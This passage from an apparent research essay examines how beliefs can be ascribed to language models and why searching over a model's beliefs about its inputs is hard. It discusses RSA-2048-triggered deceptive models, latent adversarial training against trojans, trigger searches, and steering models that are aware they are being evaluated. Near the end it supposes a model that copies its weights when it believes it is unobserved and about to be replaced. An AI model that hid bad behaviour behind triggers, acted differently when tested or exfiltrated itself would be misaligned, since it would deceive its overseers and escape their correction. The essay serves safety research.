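where *V*<sub>lines</sub> is the variance of the average answers for different lines, and *V*<sub>answers</sub> is the variance among answers after the same line. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each variance is then 0.01, and the share is 0.01/0.02, or one half. Two answers after the same line would typically differ by about 0.14, and two after different lines by about 0.20.

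In a second experiment, they sampled 20 lines of reasoning per case, asked all sixteen questions after each, and again used some of the answers to predict the others. When they used answers from a different line of reasoning about the same patient, the predictions generally got worse, sometimes much worse, but were usually still better than guessing.

An interpretationist has a reason to ascribe beliefs to individual instances of a model. If an instance playing Werewolf reasons its way to suspecting a player, that suspicion helps predict what the instance will do next, and the model's average answer would not reveal it. A representationalist could want more than predictive success, because the instance might just be rereading its conclusion in its own text each time.

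Evidence from one conversation can help predict answers in another, but this doesn't show that the weights are a believer as well, because the similarity of answers isn't enough to tell us how many believers there are. Two doctors who trained together and read the same notes will often agree, so we can predict one's conclusions from the other's, yet they are two people. A single doctor might also reach different conclusions about the same patient on two different mornings.

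"About half" also describes only the variation within a case. It would be the same whether a patient's 25 answers ranged from 0.50 to 0.54 or from 0.1 to 0.9, so it doesn't show how much of the model's opinion was fixed before it started reasoning. The experiment also doesn't test personas, because every line of reasoning came from the same ordinary prompt. Researchers could test them by having the model reason about each patient as several different characters, then checking whether evidence carries over better within a character than between characters.

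### How to ask, and whom

The choice of believer affects how we should repeat a question. Suppose we want to measure the model's overall tendency for the patient in the example. If we ask 25 times after one line of reasoning, our average will have a standard error of about 0.10, because all the answers share whatever was peculiar to that line. If we ask once after each of 25 lines, the error falls to about 0.03. But if we want to measure the belief of one instance, we should use only answers that follow its own reasoning, and averaging 25 of them gives an error of 0.02. We can collect these answers without disturbing the conversation by asking the question in a fresh copy of it each time.

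Tests for lying also depend on what counts as the believer. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts in other conversations. This makes sense if the believer is the weights, or an assistant that persists across conversations. If each conversation is a separate believer, MASK compares one believer's statement with another's opinion. The neutral answers may still be good evidence of what the instance under pressure believes, especially about well-known facts, but a conflict could also mean that this instance had honestly reached a different view.

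We need to check probes in the conversation where we use them, and checking them only on general facts isn't enough. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, probe readings on general facts stayed roughly right during a conversation while readings about chakras flipped. They also found that steering a model in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

MASK's verdict that DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday is reasonable for the weights. A single run might have believed the date it gave, but if the model answered directly, without reasoning first, the run could not have believed that date before it started writing it. The three runs had the same weights and the same prompt, so their activations were practically identical until the program picked the first piece of the date at random. So if the first run ever believed its answer of 3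 July, it formed that belief from its own output.

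## Why no one can yet search over a model's beliefs about its inputs

To find out whether DeepSeek-V3 would still guess Kalai's birthday for a user about to book a restaurant for that day, we can write the prompt and run the model. Other situations are much harder to set up. For example, nobody can write a prompt containing next year's news, so we can't directly test how a model will behave when it reads it.

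One way around this might be to change what the model believes about its input instead of the input itself. For example, we wouldn't need next year's newspaper if we could make the model believe it was reading one. If we could search through everything a model might believe about its input, we could look for beliefs that would lead it to behave badly, then train it to behave well even when it holds them. Researchers can do small parts of this, but no one can do it in general.

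### An input that nobody can write

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The factors of such a number are hard to find but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find the factors of 8,633, but could quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. A computer could check proposed factors of RSA-2048 almost instantly, but nobody has found them.

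So even someone who understood this model perfectly couldn't write the input that would make it misbehave. But if somebody publishes the factors after the model is in use, the factors will probably appear in its input sooner or later.

The same thing could already have happened with a smaller number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit number from the same series with Claude on 19 September 2026, and prints both factors. Suppose a developer had finished training a model that spring that would misbehave when shown those factors. The model would have passed every test the developer could write at the time, but since September anyone could have made it misbehave by copying the factors from a web page.

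RSA-2048 remains unfactored. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that the numbers used for encryption in practice are more than twice as long in binary as RSA-260, which an engineer factored earlier the same month. In December, a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes the rumours about RSA that followed. But according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), people familiar with the research told the *Financial Times* that it hadn't broken encryption that uses numbers the size of RSA-2048. If someone factors RSA-2048, a longer number would serve the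 example equally well.

No developer would build such a model on purpose, but Hubinger worries that training might produce a deceptive one, which would behave well during training and do something else later. That model would have a reason to look for any sign that training is over. The factors of a famous number are an unusually reliable sign, but the date might often be enough.

Ordinary testing gives some protection against a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all of *n* tests, and that its chance of doing so is the same on every occasion. If we started with no idea what that chance was, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then the probability of at least one bad action in the next *m* uses is

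*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million successful tests, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over ten thousand uses but 99.9% over a billion. As Hubinger says, the starting assumption is conservative, because we might reasonably expect random misbehaviour to be rare. The calculation also holds only if later inputs are like the tests. That condition fails if a model changes its behaviour only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, so a long record of good behaviour tells us very little about what it will do on such an input.

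### Descriptions instead of inputs

In adversarial training, developers train a second system, the adversary, to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and then penalise the model for that behaviour. Unacceptable behaviour is meant to include things like deceiving people, but not honest mistakes or failing to do anything useful, because it would be too hard to train a model that never makes mistakes.

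Adversarial training can't fix the model in Christiano's example, because the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048. Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without producing it. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description.

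Christiano sets two conditions on the descriptions the adversary may use. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model would behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find such a description easily.

These conditions conflict. If we allow only very specific descriptions, the adversary may have to solve the puzzle after all. But if we allow any description, the adversary can choose "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model behaves acceptably on an input that fits this description, because unacceptable behavior is part of the description. Christiano would allow descriptions of what an input contains and exclude ones like this.

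Hubinger suggests weighting the descriptions by how likely they are to come true. For a description *d*, the overseer estimates

P(*d*) × P(bad behaviour | *d*)

where P(*d*) is the probability that an input in actual use will fit the description. The product is the probability that an input both fits *d* and leads to bad behaviour, so it can't be higher than the model's overall probability of behaving badly. The adversary looks for the description with the highest product.

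Suppose one input in 100,000 will contain the factors once someone publishes them, and the model always misbehaves when it sees them. The product of the two probabilities is then 0.00001, which is a serious problem for a model that answers millions of questions a day. For "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", the probability that the model misbehaves on a matching input is 1 by definition. But if the model is safe, hardly any input matches the description, so the product is close to 0. We no longer have to forbid the description, because it doesn't hurt a safe model's score.

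This settles which descriptions to allow, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. We can't estimate P(bad behaviour | *d*) by running the model on inputs that contain the factors, because we don't have any such inputs. If the adversary simply offers the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", the overseer has to do all the work.

### Why transparency becomes the main problem

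The overseer in Hubinger's proposal might be a person who can consult the model itself. She needs to know that the model compares numbers in its input with RSA-2048 and acts differently if they match, which she could learn from the model's internal workings without knowing the factors. So Hubinger concludes that the core problem is transparency. He thinks the proposal should mostly succeed if we can see enough of how a model works, and has little chance otherwise.

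He says an overseer would want to see what the model knows about the world (including knowledge that affects its output without appearing there), which facts its decisions depend on most, what goal, if any, it is pursuing, and how it would behave in situations like the one with RSA-2048. To learn this, we might inspect the finished network, reward the network during training for being easy to inspect, or design it to be easier to understand.

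The overseer should start out uncertain about the model, and finding nothing wrong inside it should lead her to trust it only if it is transparent enough that she would have noticed a problem. This makes it fairly hard for a bad model to pass, but it also makes it hard for a good one, since even a perfectly safe network would fail if nobody could understand it. Hubinger thinks the most critical condition for success is that there be a model that is competitive with other models, acceptable, and transparent enough for an overseer to verify that it is acceptable.

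The overseer needs something related to Christiano's idea, discussed earlier, of a system whose answers we would trust over any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to another system. Hubinger thinks that is more than we need here, because the overseer could know less than the model about chemistry, for example, as long as she knows more than the model does about the model. He also points out that Christiano's definition concerns only what a system expects, so it doesn't specify what to look for in a network.

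### Changing the belief

Steering offers a more direct way to look for bad behaviour. If the model can believe that "this input contains the factors of RSA-2048", some pattern of activations may amount to having that belief. We could produce that pattern while the model reads an ordinary prompt and watch what it does, without having to factor RSA-2048.

To search over a model's beliefs about its inputs, we need to know which patterns of activations correspond to which propositions. Even for simple facts about cities, a probe can detect something other than the proposition it was meant to detect. Here we would also have no examples to train it on, because the model has never read the factors. We could train a probe on examples involving RSA-896, whose factors we do have, but the model doesn't react to RSA-896 and may not check for it.

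In an even worse case, a model could use the factors as a key to decode harmful instructions stored in its weights. Making the model believe that the factors are present would then have no effect, because decoding the instructions requires the actual digits. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a network. But it is possible in principle, so no method of changing beliefs could be guaranteed to reveal every kind of bad behaviour.

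The change also has to leave the model's beliefs consistent with each other. Suppose we make a model believe that it is 2030, but the prompt still mentions a meeting on 6 December 2026 as "tomorrow". The model might conclude that someone has made a mistake, or that it is being tested, and behave well for that reason. We would then have learned how it behaves when confused about the date. To find out what it would do in 2030, we would also have to change what it believes about the meeting, the latest phones, who is in government and so on.

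Attention makes this harder because when we change information in one place, the original can come back from another, as it did when Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Othello has exact rules, so they could at least tell whether an edited position made sense, but nobody has such rules for everything a model might believe about an email.

Some combinations of activations can't occur. Suppose a layer receives one number *x* and passes on two, *x* and *x*². It can produce (1, 1) and (2, 4), but no input makes it produce (1, 5). If we set the activations to (1, 5) and the rest of the network does something terrible, that is no evidence of how the network will behave in use.

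In a real network, it can be very hard to tell whether a state is impossible or just difficult to produce. RSA-2048 is known not to be prime, so its factors exist. But Hubinger points out that a model could also wait for something when nobody knows whether any input could contain it. A model that waits for something impossible is harmless, but we might not be able to tell from its activations whether what it waits for is impossible.

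There are also too many combinations of beliefs to try them all. If a model might have beliefs about its input on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user is a child or whether anyone will read the output, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible combinations. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

A search doesn't have to try every combination of beliefs if each belief has a separate effect. If believing that nobody will read the output always makes a model a little less careful, we can discover this by changing that belief alone, and 100 such tests would cover a list of 100 beliefs. We could also test all 4,950 pairs. The search becomes hopeless when bad behaviour requires one particular combination of many beliefs and getting half of them right has no visible effect. A deceptive model would have reason to work this way,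 since reacting to a partial match could expose it too early.

Finally, we have to distinguish a model that behaves badly from one we have broken. If we can change a model's activations as much as we like, we can make it output almost anything. In the extreme case, we could raise the probability of each word of a threat just before the model produces it. The threat would then come from us rather than from the model's beliefs or aims.

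Smaller changes made in earlier layers are better evidence, because the model's own processing then has more influence on the output. It would also help to make the same change in a model that we have good reason to trust. If that model starts making threats too, the change probably explains them. But the two models may represent the same proposition differently, so we can't just copy the numbers from one to the other. Some harmless beliefs should also lead to alarming output, such as threats from a model that believes it is writing a villain's lines for a film.

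### A case where the beliefs are known exactly

Several of these difficulties disappear for very small networks trained on artificial data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on strings of symbols from random processes whose rules they knew. Each process moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. For an ideal observer who knew the rules but saw only the symbols, Bayes' rule determines exactly how strongly to believe that the process is in each hidden state.

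For example, a process might repeat three steps: it outputs 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 according to a fair coin toss. An observer who starts watching at a random moment gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it can't have come from the step that always outputs 0. The step that always outputs 1 was certain to produce it, while the coin toss had only a 1/2 chance, so the observer now gives these two steps probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The next step is therefore the coin toss with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is also 1, it must have come from the coin toss, so the observer knows that a 0 will follow.

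We can work out every set of beliefs that this observer could ever have:

| Symbols seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any longer string leads to one of the last three rows, where the observer is certain. So if we changed a network's activations to represent an even chance between the fixed 0 and the coin toss, we would know at once that no string could have put it in that state.

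Shai and colleagues could read such degrees of belief from the transformers' activations with a linear map. One process had three hidden states, so each set of beliefs corresponds to a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal, and the points read from the activations formed the same fractal. In another process, different beliefs about the hidden state sometimes lead to the same prediction of the next symbol. The network still represented those beliefs differently, although the information was spread over several layers.

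This is good evidence that learning to predict symbols can make a network represent what produced them, including differences that don't affect the very next symbol. But the researchers knew which beliefs to look for because they had written the process themselves. No one can write down the process that produces the emails and code people send to a language model, or list that process's hidden states. These small transformers also only predict symbols, so there was no good or bad behaviour to search for.

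### Training against changes inside the network

We can avoid the problem of identifying propositions if we only want to make a model safer and don't need to know what it believes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let an adversary change a network's activations directly. They then train the network to give the right output anyway. If *f* stands for the layers before the change and *g* for the layers after it, the training tries to make

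max L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε,

as small as possible on average. Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right output and L measures how wrong the network's output is. The adversary chooses the change δ that does the most damage within the size limit ε, and the training then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Casper and colleagues also keep each activation within the range that normal inputs produce, to avoid pushing the network into irrelevant states.

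They tested the method on networks with planted faults, called trojans. In one experiment, an image classifier learned to give a particular wrong label whenever a picture contained a certain patch or natural feature. They then trained it further on ordinary pictures without these triggers, using either their method, which changes activations, or normal adversarial training, which changes the pictures themselves. They measured how much each method improved the balance between accuracy on ordinary pictures and resistance to attacks and triggers. The improvement from their method was 68% greater for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack, 68% greater for the patches and 1.5% greater for the natural features.

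The gains were much smaller in a program that detects descriptions of injuries in text. There, latent adversarial training did 1.1% better against unfamiliar attacks that people had written and 1.0% better at removing trojans. The two methods were also more alike here, because the normal one changed the numbers that represent each word rather than the words themselves. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to change by trying several, so someone who didn't know what to test for might choose a worse one. With some settings, both methods made a language model more likely to respond to its trojan.

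Latent adversarial training alters a network's internal states directly, so nobody has to write the dangerous input or know which proposition a change represents. Casper and colleagues note that no real input could produce some of these states. They see this as an advantage, because it lets the method cover faults that developers haven't thought of. This seems reasonable for training, since making a model behave well in impossible situations does no harm as long as it can still do its job. But when an altered network misbehaves, we don't learn whether any real situation would have the same effect.

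The limit ε on the size of the adversary's changes is also hard to set for the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. If ε is too small, the adversary may be unable to make the model react as if the factors were present. If it is too large, the adversary can force bad outputs from any model, and training has to counter changes that have nothing to do with the factors. I know of no way to choose ε without already knowing roughly what the dangerous state looks like.

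### Searching for the text

Other researchers start from a suspected behaviour and look for text that would produce it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) follows Irving and colleagues in calling such text a "bad context". We can check the result of this kind of search. If someone says that a prompt will make a model insert a flaw into a program, we can run the prompt and look at the program. We have no similar way to check a claim about what a model believes.

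Graham and colleagues collected 715 tasks, 205 of which involve writing text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Finding such text helps with the problem of impossible states because it shows that a real input can produce that much of the feature. A search that used the model's internal calculations produced a stronger response than text written by GPT-4o for 97% of the features, counting only text that met a rough standard of natural wording. But a single feature is much less than a complete set of beliefs about an input.

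In 500 other tasks, the aim is to change one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different word later on. A search can easily succeed at this in the wrong way. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and the search had to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as the economists' verdict. It inserted a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, which made the model predict "rash" in the sense of a skin condition. The search succeeded by its score, but we learned nothing about what would make the model predict that economists would call the plan hasty.

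The remaining ten tasks use models with hidden triggers. Graham and colleagues trained some of them to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password, and another to do so when a system log suggested that someone was auditing the model. They tried two search methods. Both change a text one token at a time, but only one also rewards natural wording.

| Trigger | Found by the first method | Found by the second method |
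|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |

The searches failed completely once the password had two tokens. Graham and colleagues explain that the search gets no sign of progress until it has the whole password. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion pairs, and if the model reacts to only one of them, a nearly correct pair looks no better than any other. A search over beliefs would have the same problem if bad behaviour depended on a particular combination. The passwords were also made of ordinary English words, which are far simpler than the factors of a 617-digit number.

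The searches did slightly better with a model that produces abuse when the prompt contains news from after its training data ended. The better method scored 1.1 out of 10 for producing plausible recent headlines. It found some relevant subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, partly because a single word was sometimes enough to trigger the abuse.

Graham and colleagues then helped the search for the audit trigger by training a probe to recognise the trigger from the model's activations. The search looked for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. The resulting texts were much more like the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 0% in the table, which measures how often the search found text that matched the trigger. Even so, the result is the best evidence here that searching through something like a model's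 beliefs can work much better than searching through words.

But they needed examples of the trigger to train the probe. The method therefore lets us turn a known internal state into text, though we still have to find out which state to look for. It would not help with RSA-2048, because no search could find the factors even if we knew exactly which state they would produce.

The model may also have no stored belief about the trigger for us to find. A person may have no idea that she would lie to protect a friend until the police ask her where he is. A model that works out what to do by reasoning might likewise have no list of situations in which it would behave badly. We would then have to produce enough of the situation, in its input or its activations, for that reasoning to take place.

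### Making a model believe that it isn't being tested

Researchers have tried changing one important belief about the input by itself, the model's belief that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it believes this, its developers will think it behaves better than it does. They could make their tests more realistic, or leave the tests as they are and change the belief.

Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. To make a model whose behaviour depended on whether it believed it was being tested, they trained a language model on documents saying that it adds type hints to its Python code during tests but not in normal use. (Type hints are harmless notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles.) The documents also said that a particular cue always meant a test. The researchers then trained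 the model further, rewarding it for adding type hints in tests, and it came to use them more often in tests than elsewhere.

The researchers then steered the model away from representing its situation as a test, and it began writing code as it would in normal use, even when the prompt contained the cue that was supposed to prove it was a test. They had calculated the change to its activations using the original model, before the special training. This matters because developers who suspected a real model of behaving differently in tests wouldn't have examples of the hidden behaviour to work from.

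This is the closest of these methods to changing what a model believes about its input and watching what it does. It deals with the problem of identifying propositions, but only for one proposition, because researchers can easily write prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't, and then compare the activations. It also avoids the search, since the researchers already knew which belief they wanted to change. The model went on writing normal code, so they had good reason to think they hadn't just broken it.

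But Hua and colleagues could tell that the steering had worked partly because they already knew how the model behaved when it took itself to be in normal use. With an unfamiliar model, good behaviour after steering could mean that the model is safe, or that it still suspects a test. The tools described earlier that put activations into words might help to tell these apart, but steering might remove suspicion from a tool's output without changing the model's belief.

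The model may also infer from its other beliefs that it is being tested. A prompt might describe a company that doesn't exist and give the model access to an email account with only three messages. Steering could make the model less inclined to think about tests without making the company seem any more real. This probably makes little difference for a habit as simple as adding type hints, but it would matter more for a model that examined the account carefully before doing anything risky.

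A dangerous action may also depend on several beliefs. Suppose a model would copy its own weights to another computer only if it believed that it wasn't being tested, that nobody was reading its logs and that its developers were about to replace it. Changing only the first belief would not reveal this behavior. Researchers could try all eight combinations of three yes-or-no beliefs, but they would first have to know which three beliefs to change.
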